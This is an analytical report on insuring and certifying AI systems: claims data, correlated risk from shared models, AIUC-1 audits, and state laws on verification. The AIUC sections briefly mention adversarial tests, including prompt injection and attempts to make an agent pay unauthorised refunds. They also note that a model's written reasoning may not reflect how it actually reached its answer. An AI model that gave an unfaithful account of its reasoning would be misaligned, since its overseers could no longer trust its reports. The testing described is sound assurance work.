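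Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, have also compared Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers. Liability claims are closer to what a policy pays for. Waymo (2024) covers 25.3 million driverless miles, and its human benchmark comes from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, according to Jang's account of the study. Human drivers would have had roughly 75 and 25 over the same distance, so Waymo's claim rates were 88% and 92% lower.

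Two injury claims are enough to show that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers, but too few to set an accurate premium. At the usual 95% confidence level, a count of two is consistent with an underlying average of between about 0.2 and 7 claims. Even an average of seven would be some 70% below the human figure, but a premium based on it would be 30 times as high as one based on 0.2. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, about eight times the distance in the claims study, so a new comparison could be much more precise.

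The choice of what to count matters too, as the table shows.

| Event | Source | Number | Miles | Events per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability claim | Waymo | 11 | 25.3 million | 0.4 |
| Police-reportable crash | Jergler | 64 | 50 million | 1.3 |
| Crash in the federal reports | Jang | 648 | 116 million | 5.6 |

The highest rate is about 13 times the lowest. The rates cover different periods, and Jang's crash count may include crashes with a human supervisor on board, although the mileage excludes supervised miles. But most of the gap is probably because many reported crashes are minor or someone else's fault. An insurer that treated every incident report as a claim would charge far too much.

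Jang shows how an insurer could use the federal reports of 648 crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The credibility formula gives a weight of 0.46 to the record of Phoenix, the city with the most miles, and 0.12 to that of Austin, the city with the fewest. Blending each city's crash rate with the four-city average raises Phoenix's estimate from 2.9 to 4.4 crashes per million miles and lowers Austin's from 10.2 to 6.1. Even with hundreds of crashes, the insurer would rely more on the average than on any one city's record.

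Crash rates in new cities are even harder to predict. Jang's model gives a range of 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles for Boston and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The central estimates of about 1.2 and 0.7 look too low, because every city in the data had at least 2.9. The model may omit the effect of the software version that most of the cars used. Still, the estimates respond sensibly to experience. Boston's central estimate would halve if the first million miles there brought no crashes, and nearly double if they brought three.

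Software updates also limit how long data from past miles stay useful. Jang found three versions of Waymo's software in less than a year of reports and treats each release as a sudden change in risk. Human drivers as a group change much more gradually. This may be one reason insurers remain cautious. NAMIC, a trade association for US mutual insurers, wants credible loss data on the frequency, severity and cause of crashes and on repair costs before insurers set different rates for automated and human-driven miles, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

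Clinics would struggle to match even this record. They could count scans as easily as Waymo counts miles, but a missed tumour is much harder to notice than a crash. Waymo also runs its own fleet, so one company holds the mileage, crash reports and car recordings. For an X-ray system, the developer knows the software, each clinic knows its own patients, and a different hospital may find the cancer.

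### A thousand deployers and one model

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent of each other. Dentists' losses mostly are, although a faulty batch of implants could bring claims against many dentists at once. AI deployers that buy the same model are exposed to the same faults, so their losses are more likely to occur together.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 2% chance of a claim this year. It expects 20 claims. If *n* is the number of deployers, *p* the chance of a claim and *ρ* the correlation between any two deployers, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

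*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*].

With no correlation, the variance is 19.6 and the standard deviation is about 4, so the insurer can be fairly sure of receiving between 11 and 29 claims. With a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is 51 times larger and the standard deviation rises to about 32.

| How the 1,000 deployers are linked | Expected claims | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
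| No link | 20 | 4 |
| Ten unrelated models with 100 deployers each, correlation of 0.05 within each group | 20 | 11 |
| One shared model, correlation of 0.05 | 20 | 32 |

A correlation as small as 0.05 could arise if, in 99 years out of 100, the model works as usual and about 17 of the deployers face a claim, but in the remaining year a bad update leads to claims against about 330 of them. The long-run average is still 20 claims a year. At £20,000 a claim, the bad year costs £6.6 million, while the insurer has collected only £615,000 in premiums.

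The insurer would need about £6 million in spare capital to survive that year. If its investors wanted a 10% annual return, it would have to add about £600 to each premium, almost doubling the price, even though the average deployer is no more dangerous than before. If the deployers' losses were unrelated, a 1-in-100 bad year would bring only about 31 claims.

Past claims would give the insurer little warning. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without seeing the bad update, and if it then set its price from those ten years, it would charge about £520 instead of £615. Adding customers who share the model wouldn't help much either. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 unrelated deployers cuts the standard deviation from 22% of expected claims to 7%, but if they all share one model with the same correlation, it stays at almost 160%. A year of records from 1,000 such deployers is about as useful for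 estimating the claim rate as a year from 20 unrelated ones.

No one seems to have published a measurement of the real correlation, so 0.05 could be much too high or too low. Clinics that use the same model have different scanners and patients, and radiologists who check its output will catch some of the errors. But deployers with different models can still face claims together, because a single court ruling that made it easier to sue over AI would affect all of them.

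CSIS regards this concentration as a risk that no insurer has yet priced credibly, and compares it to terrorism or a pandemic. An insurer can reduce the risk by asking every customer which model it uses and limiting the number of customers covered on each model, as the row with ten models suggests. This can be difficult because two products with different names may run on the same model without the deployer knowing.

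### How insurable does the industry think AI is?

The insurance scholar Baruch Berliner set out nine tests of whether insurers can cover a risk. Five concern the losses. They should be random, frequent enough to estimate, moderate on average and not ruinous at worst, and the customer shouldn't know far more about them than the insurer does. The other four require an affordable premium, an acceptable policy limit, and cover that is legal and consistent with public policy.

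The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry research body, applied these tests to generative AI. The summary in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) lists three problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what customers and insurers know. CSIS describes the same assessment differently. It lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the failed tests, and it says in one passage that five other tests are under strain and in another that six are.

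The difference matters because insurers may get enough claims data with time, but more claims will do little to reduce the maximum loss, which depends on how many deployers share a model and how badly it can fail. The Geneva Association accepts that limited data makes the frequency of losses hard to estimate today, but it expects enough losses in the medium term to make an estimate possible. The incident database that CSIS proposes would help insurers estimate frequency and severity, but it wouldn't make a bad update less costly.

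The assessment is based on judgment, and the Geneva Association calls its own ratings subjective. *The Actuary's Insights*, which applies the same framework, also notes that little historical data exists on generative AI losses. But the association did survey 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries. Businesses that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a severe failure were keener on cover than others, which suggests that adverse selection is a real danger.

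The Geneva Association gives older kinds of AI a better assessment because it thinks systems built for a narrow task, such as classifying or predicting, have more predictable risks and clearer legal precedents. Most software that flags tumours on X-rays would fall into this group, but a chatbot that advises patients would not. That's encouraging for the X-ray clinic, but the association is probably too optimistic in listing an acceptable maximum loss among these systems' strengths, because a narrow tool can still fail in a thousand clinics at once if they all buy the same one.

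## What can an insurer verify about an AI system?

AI insurers have few past claims to go on, so they have to judge a system mainly by examining it. They can check details that an ordinary insurance certificate doesn't include, such as which software a clinic uses, whether staff follow the clinic's own rules, and how often the software misses tumours on test images.

### What a certificate might mean

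If the X-ray clinic hung its AI insurance certificate in the waiting room, a patient could draw any of four conclusions from it, and each would require different evidence.

| What the patient might conclude | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic has a policy | The insurer's confirmation of the dates, limit and exclusions | The insurer may have asked nothing about the software |
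| The clinic answered the insurer's questions | The application form and supporting documents | The answers may be mistaken or out of date |
| Someone tested the clinic's controls | An auditor's report, system logs and the results of attempts to get round the controls | The controls may work while the software still misses tumours |
| The system is acceptably safe | The current version's error rate on similar patients, a stated limit to compare it with, and monitoring since the test | The test may have left out rare failures or unusual patients |

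Controls are safeguards, such as a rule that a radiologist reads every scan or a software setting that enforces the rule. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, certifies and insures AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. It gives the example of testing a control on an agent that might pay unauthorised refunds. The company using the agent can show its settings, its cap on refunds and its payment records. An independent tester then tries to make the agent pay an unauthorised refund.

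If every attack fails, the insurer has good evidence that the restriction works against those attacks, but it still doesn't know whether the agent gives ordinary customers the right refund. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, accepts that neither assurance nor certification should imply "a guarantee of safety".

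### From application form to test results

Underwriting usually starts with a form. Beazley, a specialist insurer, now requires customers to answer structured questions about AI governance to get cover, according to CSIS. But CSIS also reports that insurers generally can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, argues that insurers should demand more paperwork instead of excluding AI from coverage. They could ask for records of data quality, bias checks, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and plans for handling incidents. The piece recommends cyber insurance as a model, although cyber questionnaires often failed to capture how companies had actually set up their protections. More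 specific questions could help, because an insurer can check the answer to "Which version read your scans on 1 March?" against the clinic's logs, while a "yes" to "Do you have strong human oversight?" is hard to verify.

The insurer next needs a description of the system it is covering. AIUC recommends recording the model and its version, the instructions and data it receives, the tools it can use, and the points at which a person must approve its actions. It also recommends defining an "operating envelope", the conditions in which the system is approved to work. The clinic's envelope might be chest X-rays of adults, taken on two named scanners, with a radiologist reading every image.

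A developer's own certificate can't replace this description. AIUC argues that testing only the underlying model can't show whether a particular organisation has set it up properly. An accurate X-ray system could perform badly at a clinic with an old scanner, or at one where staff had turned off the alerts. Compulsory insurance for deployers would therefore require some checking at each one, which is expensive when the deployer is small.

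The insurer could then test the system on old scans whose outcomes are known. Suppose it will cover the clinic only if the software misses no more than 10% of visible tumours. It runs the software on 100 X-rays that show cancer, and the software misses six. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could still be as high as 11.5%, so the clinic hasn't shown that the software meets the standard. With 60 misses in 1,000, the upper limit would be about 7.4%, and the software would pass.

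If 1% of the clinic's scans show a visible tumour, the clinic would need 100,000 scans to find 1,000 such X-rays, which would take five years at 20,000 scans a year. Several clinics could pool their images, or the insurer could rely on the developer's tests, but either way the results would come partly from other scanners and other patients. The insurer would also have to keep the test images away from the developer, which could otherwise train the software on them.

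Insurers can also ask for logs of what an AI agent did. AIUC prefers these to the reasoning some models write out before they act, because that reasoning may not match how the model reached its answer. If an agent paid the wrong refund, a log of the customer's request, the payment and any human approval would be better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

### Conditions, monitoring and updates

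After the tests, the insurer can refuse cover, raise the price or attach conditions. For example, it might cover the clinic only if a radiologist reads every scan, or only for scans of adults. These conditions are most useful when the insurer can check them during the year. It could use a log of when each radiologist opened each image to check whether anyone looked, but not how carefully they did so.

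The clinic could also regularly tell the insurer how often radiologists overrule the software. A sudden change would be a reason to investigate, but a steady rate wouldn't prove that the software is safe, because if radiologists come to trust it too much, they will overrule it less often even if it is getting worse. It would be better, though more expensive, to have radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's answer.

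AIUC lists changes that should trigger a new assessment, including a new model version, new data sources, a different group of customers, and weaker human oversight. It generally prefers to retest only what the change affects. That keeps costs down if the developer can show which parts are unaffected, but a small change to a model can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. For the X-ray software, rerunning the same 1,000 images after each update would probably be cheap, because most of the cost is in collecting them.

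The clinic also has to know when the developer updates the software, so their contract would need to require notice. The insurance policy would need to say whether cover continues while the new version awaits testing. Suspending cover would put the clinic in breach of a duty to insure through no fault of its own, while continuing it would leave the insurer covering untested software. Letting the clinic keep the old version until the new one passes would avoid both problems, but many developers update centrally and don't offer that choice.

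### Insurance against poor performance

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a product called aiSure that pays when an AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed level. In an example from CSIS, Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance. Armilla, a smaller specialist, also assesses a customer's model before offering cover.

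A small change in accuracy can greatly change the price of this kind of cover. Suppose a developer promises that its X-ray software will flag at least 90% of tumours, measured each year on 500 confirmed cancers, and an insurer will pay £200,000 if the software falls short. Software with a true detection rate of 92% would fail the test by chance about one year in 20, so the expected payout would be about £10,000 a year. If the true rate fell to 88%, the software would fail about nine years in ten, and the expected payout would rise to about £180,000 a year.

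A four-point fall in accuracy therefore makes the cover 18 times as expensive, even if nobody sues. A liability premium would change much less. If the system missed 12% of tumours instead of 8%, expected claims would rise by about half, and the insurer would need years of claims to notice the increase.

But a performance policy doesn't replace liability insurance. It normally pays the business that relied on the software, not the patient whose tumour it missed, and the payment depends on average performance rather than on whether the software harmed a particular person. If the software found 91% of tumours in a year, the clinic could receive nothing, even if a patient died from a tumour it missed.

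This cover also needs a result both sides can measure soon after the policy starts. A lender can often compare a screening tool's output with the documents it processed, but a clinic may wait months or years to learn which patients had cancer. A recruiter may never learn how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. An initial assessment, by Munich Re, Armilla or anyone else, describes only the version the assessor saw, so its value later in the policy depends on how soon the assessor reassesses the system after an update.

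### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC has built its cover around its own standard, AIUC-1, which it launched in 2025. The standard is written for AI agents, which probably doesn't include software that only flags X-rays, but AIUC-1 is a useful example because its process is unusually well documented. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

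A company first chooses which agents to submit for certification. Schellman, an AIUC-accredited auditor, says the whole process typically takes four to eight weeks and that AIUC's own team helps the company find and fix gaps before certification. Sensiba, another auditor, lists tests for invented answers, unsafe tool use, data leaks, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in text it reads. The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

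The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company whose own agent is certified. The tests are much more frequent than an annual insurance renewal, but a bad update can still go unnoticed until the next one. If the clinic's X-ray software were tested on this schedule and an update made it worse the day after a test, the clinic could read 5,000 scans with it before the next test.

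LRQA, an assurance company that works with AIUC, describes testing with thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. If an agent passed every one of 3,000 tests typical of its real work, an insurer could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. An agent that handled a million conversations a year might still fail almost 1,000 times. But simulated attacks aren't typical conversations. They are more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating how many ordinary customers an agent will harm, which the insurer needs to know to set its price.

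AIUC publishes the standard's requirements and controls, so anyone can see what certified companies are supposed to do, but it is harder to find out how a particular agent performed. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser advises buyers to ask the company which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. He also advises them to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A large corporate customer can insist on an answer, but an ordinary user of the agent probably can't.

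Zeltser also points out that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society parts of the standard. A company might therefore meet one requirement by resisting thousands of attacks and another by producing a suitable policy. Both count towards the same certificate, though they support different conclusions in the table above.

### Who sells what they certify

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. LRQA reports that certification "unlocked" an insurance policy for the voice agents of ElevenLabs, an AI speech company. Companies seeking certification choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business.

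Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if a certified agent caused claims.

This is more convincing if AIUC itself pays a large share of each claim. Suppose that accepting a doubtful customer brings in £30,000 and adds £50,000 to expected claims. A company that pays all the claims loses £20,000. One that keeps the £30,000 but passes nine-tenths of the claims to another insurer gains £25,000. The second company might still be careful, because the other insurer would eventually notice the losses, but that could take years if claims arrive slowly.

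Fortune (2025) quotes Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, comparing the company's role to crash testing: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." The comparison is only partly right, because AIUC's customers are the companies whose agents it tests. Car insurers, not carmakers, fund the US institute that crash-tests and rates cars.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue more broadly in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that small AI companies buy insurance to win contracts from larger ones, so they have to adopt whatever safeguards the insurer requires. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout consults for it. Their argument works best when the larger companies care about safety and understand the certificate. If the larger companies only want to see that a certificate exists, AI companies will look for the easiest one to get.

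AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and says organisations should be free to use other methods of assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could create "correlated false confidence". If a popular test missed a fault, every system that passed could have it, and an insurer that used the test to choose its customers could be covering the same fault in all of them.

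### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator at 473 industrial plants over two years. State rules already required private audits of these plants' pollution. Each plant hired its own auditor, and a lenient auditor could expect more work.

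The researchers left this system in place for about half of the plants. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. So out of every 100 plants, auditors passed 93, of which at least 52 were over the limit. A pass was almost worthless as evidence, because it raised the chance that a plant was within the limit from 41%, the rate for all plants, to at most 44%.

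Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Honest reports apparently made the threat of punishment more credible, although the regulator's legal powers hadn't changed.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone. Random assignment, repeat measurements and bonuses for accuracy may all have helped. The trial also took place where auditors had been badly underpaid and the regulator relied heavily on their reports. AI auditors who worry about their reputation with large corporate clients may be more honest than those auditors were, though credit rating agencies also had reputations to protect and still inflated ratings.

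Some AI tests would be easy to organise in the same way. A second team could rerun a random share of an auditor's tests on the same version of the X-ray software and compare the scores. A judgement about whether a clinic's management takes safety seriously would be harder to repeat. The Gujarat method therefore suits measured error rates much better than reviews of policies and procedures.

An insurer could choose and pay the auditor itself, and it could lose money if the auditor was too lenient. But an insurer that wants to keep a customer may still prefer a lenient auditor, especially if a rival offers cover without an audit. A regulator or a fund shared by all insurers would face less of that pressure.

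### Independent verification organisations

Several US states are considering a more formal role for outside checkers. Fathom, a non-profit funded by philanthropists, has spent two years promoting one model, which it describes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Under this model, the government sets standards for outcomes and licenses expert organisations to check whether AI systems meet them, and AI companies choose whether to take part. A company that passes gets a trusted label and a clearer legal position. This separates the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard, roles that AIUC-1 partly combines. CSIS wants governments to license such organisations because they could provide information that insurers lack.

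The law in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only requires a legislative commission to study the idea of an AI auditing framework, and does not itself license anyone. The commission had to consider whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough, what a scheme would cost and whether licensing would be feasible, and to report by 1 November 2026. A Virginia bill would have created a framework, with licences from the state's technology agency, according to VPAP (2026), which tracks the state's politics. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) nonetheless groups Virginia with Connecticut and California as states that have one.

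A legislative summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), written before the bill became law, describes a pilot in which up to five verification organisations would check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The governor signed the act in May 2026, and the pilot is due to begin on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems.

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The second requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not carry out audits covered by the law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade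 association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing.

Neither law requires a clinic to have its AI audited. California's SB 813 states that nobody needs to hire a verification organisation to develop or use AI in the state. Illinois will require the largest developers to have annual independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), but its law doesn't cover a clinic that only uses AI.

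The Californian audits may also be narrower than an insurer would like. The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A clinic could pass by having the right procedures, even if its software missed more tumours than its rivals' did. A verification organisation must have expertise in measuring AI risks, so it could offer a fuller assessment, but the law doesn't require it to publish one.

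California's rules on payment are weaker than those in the Gujarat trial.

| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | The company chooses its auditor, but AIUC runs the technical tests | The company seeking certification | AIUC accredits auditors and reviews their reports |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, with no routine repeat measurements |
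| Gujarat, trial | Random assignment | A central fund | Teams that repeated a random sample of measurements |
| California's SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | Usually the company, at market rates | A state agency that can suspend or end a designation |

SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result. That would stop a company from paying a bonus for a pass, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract. The auditor law also bans auditors with financial or business interests that could impair their independence. An earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* argues that even rigorous tests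 may fall short if people doubt the testers' impartiality or competence. California has so far done more about competence than impartiality.

The legislature also dropped a benefit for certified developers. An earlier version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its system was certified when it injured someone, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The presumption would have made claims harder to win, which could have lowered certified developers' premiums without making their systems safer.

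### Would anyone outside see the results?

The price of a commercial policy is normally private, and publishing it would be of limited use to outsiders who didn't also know how much activity the policy covered. Suppose one clinic pays £30,000 to cover 20,000 scans a year and another pays £45,000 to cover 60,000. The second clinic pays a higher premium but only 75p a scan, compared with £1.50 at the first.

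Even the price per scan may be a poor guide to how often the software makes errors. The second clinic could be charged less because its patients are half as likely to sue after the same injury, even if its software is no more accurate. It may also have a larger excess, a lower limit or an insurer that is cutting prices to win business. An outsider would need all these details to compare the clinics, and would still have only an indirect estimate of the error rate that the insurer had measured directly.

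Publishing the test results would be simpler. US car insurers don't reveal what each driver pays, but anyone can look up the crash ratings from the institute they fund. A public page for the clinic could similarly give its software's miss rate, the details of the test, and who chose and paid the tester. Patients might not read it, but journalists, regulators or other hospitals could.

Current schemes fall well short of this. Under California's auditor law, the auditor gives its report to the company it has audited, and the state publishes information about the auditor. Verification organisations must send the state an annual report on their methods and funding, with some redactions allowed, but they don't have to send the results for each system. AIUC suggests that financial firms share different amounts of evidence with boards, supervisors, auditors, business partners and technical staff,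 but it doesn't include customers.

Companies have some good reasons to keep test details secret. A detailed account of how testers broke into an agent could help criminals do the same, and test scans lose much of their value once a developer can train on them. Neither reason justifies withholding a miss rate. Companies may fear that a poor result would drive away customers or help someone sue them. A voluntary scheme would mostly attract companies that expect to do well.

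*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes a digital certificate that states the approved use, its conditions and its expiry date. Anyone could check whether the certificate had been revoked, which would prevent an old one from passing as current after the software had changed. The certificate would also carry a code calculated from the supporting evidence, which would reveal any later tampering. It wouldn't show whether the evidence was any good, because a careless test would also produce a valid code.

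Insurers could also easily publish the share of applicants they refuse or require to improve before offering cover. A high refusal rate would make a certificate more informative, provided insurers refused applicants because of their test results and not to avoid small clinics.

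## Where is insurance already a condition of running an AI system?

Companies that run driverless cars must insure them or prove in some other way that they can pay for a crash. Such duties are rare outside transport. An AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah has malpractice cover, but the company that runs it seems to have bought the cover by choice. The European Parliament asked for compulsory AI insurance in 2020, but the European Commission never proposed it.

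### Driverless cars

California's Vehicle Code requires a company to have $5 million of financial backing before it tests driverless cars on public roads or puts them into general use. The company can buy insurance, post a surety bond or prove that it can insure itself. With a surety bond, a third party promises to pay if the company doesn't, and then claims the money back from the company. This protects the victim much as insurance does, but the company still bears the cost of the crash.

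The duty to insure falls on the car's "manufacturer", which includes a company that fits self-driving technology to someone else's vehicle. Waymo both develops its system and runs the cars, so the developer and the deployer are the same company. Lawmakers writing a similar law for X-ray software would have to choose whether the developer or the deployer must insure.

The $5 million minimum is the same for a company with five cars as for one with a thousand, and Waymo's low claim rates don't reduce it. It may not cover even one bad crash. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. Cruise reportedly settled for between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors could afford the difference, but a start-up with only the minimum cover might not have been able to. California's motor vehicle department, not an insurer,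 took Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

China's national rules from 2021 require companies that test automated cars on public roads to have at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) of accident insurance or an equivalent guarantee for each car, in addition to ordinary compulsory motor insurance. A company testing eight cars would therefore need more cover in total than California requires. Neither minimum depends on how safely the cars drive, although an insurer can charge more to cover a dangerous fleet for the same amount.

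In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an officially recognised automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures. They have to show that the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself, but no longer have to prove that anyone was careless. Compensation is reduced if the injured person was partly to blame. For example, if a cyclist's injuries are worth £200,000 and the cyclist was a quarter to blame, the insurer pays £150,000.

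When the insurer then pursues the developer or anyone else at fault, it has to prove negligence or a defect, which the cyclist did not have to do. If the insurer fails, it bears the loss and will probably recover it through higher premiums.

Under the Act, a policy can exclude the owner's own injuries if the owner ignored a safety-critical software update. The insurer must still pay the cyclist, but can reclaim the money from the owner if the policy allows it.

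A similar law for AI in medicine would help the family of the man with the missed tumour, because they would no longer have to prove that anyone at the clinic was careless. They would still have to show that missing the tumour caused his death. This is usually much harder to show after a late diagnosis than after a car crash, because the cancer might have killed the patient anyway.

### Did Utah require Doctronic to have insurance?

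Doctronic, a US company with a health chatbot, has offered AI prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or prescription label. The AI checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and decides whether a renewal is appropriate. It sends difficult cases to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs, and the list of eligible medicines has 191 entries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

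State law normally reserves this work for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive such rules temporarily so that companies can test AI under supervision.

Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to company officials cited by Medical Economics (2026) when the pilot was announced. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls this cover "contractual", which suggests that Utah required it.

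The contract doesn't support that. Doctronic and two state bodies signed it in October 2025, and it is available as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It requires Doctronic to have the "financial resources" to use the technology responsibly, but doesn't specify an amount or an insurance policy. One clause requires Doctronic to cover claims against the two state bodies, which protects the state rather than patients.

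The contract also states that it is the entire agreement between the parties, which makes an unpublished insurance condition unlikely. The office can prescribe extra safeguards, so it could still require cover. But under the contract as written, Doctronic could let its policy lapse without breaking any term, as long as it still had enough money, and it wouldn't have to tell its patients.

Patients keep their right to sue, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) found in May that Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

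These terms could make the malpractice policy almost worthless to patients. If a court enforced the cap, a patient with a $300,000 injury might receive $200, even if the policy had a limit of $1 million. A court might well refuse to enforce the cap, but the patient would first have to challenge it. The insurer would have little reason to object to terms that reduce what it pays. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for claims over AI renewals.

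Russia makes insurance a condition of some AI experiments. A 2020 law lets companies test new technology under relaxed rules, and a 2024 amendment requires participants using AI to insure their liability for harm to other people's lives, health or property. The amendment also provides for a commission to investigate how such harm occurred. The insurance requirement applies only within these experiments.

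### What Utah checks instead

Utah relies mainly on doctors' reviews to check whether Doctronic's AI is safe. The agreement divides the pilot into three phases, with less review in each successive phase. The last column of the table shows how likely the doctors would be to see a dangerous error if the AI made one in every 1,000 renewals. These probabilities are based on one renewal per patient in the first two phases, 10,000 renewals a month in the third, and doctors recognising every error they see.

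| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Chance of seeing at least one dangerous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy gets it | 22% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | 63% |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | 39–63% a month |

If doctors found no dangerous errors in the first 1,250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 420, at 95% confidence. In the third phase, the AI in this example would make about ten dangerous errors a month, and doctors would see at most one of them on average. The reviews would be good at catching common mistakes but could easily miss a rare, fatal one.

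Doctronic must also send the state monthly reports on how many renewals the AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints. It must report any harm to patients that it learns about and, within 30 days of the pilot's end, any lawsuits. An insurer would want much the same information to set a premium, especially the counts of both renewals and problems.

About three months after the launch, the state had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In cases where the AI and Doctronic's doctors disagreed, the company rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office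 did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said they had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgement, because a doctor needs to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the medicine still works.

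The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This was a good answer for the first phase, but a weaker one to the board's main worry about renewals that no doctor would check in advance.

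Two weeks later, the office acknowledged some of the risk in its May memo, accepting that missing records matter most in the care of long-term conditions, which is what the pilot covers. Prescription databases show which drugs a patient collected, but not blood tests or a doctor's notes. The office recommended encouraging but not requiring patients to share their full health records, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider and might lose access under a requirement.

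The memo also proposed stricter rules for particular drugs, after criticism from members of the state's medicine and pharmacy boards. The AI would stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor regularly and have up-to-date blood tests on file. These changes seem inconsistent with the memo's earlier claim that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

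The memo credits the changes to clinical experts and the boards' critics, and nothing in it suggests that the malpractice policy influenced the choice of drugs. A malpractice insurer could have sought the same changes by refusing to cover flecainide or charging more for blood thinners.

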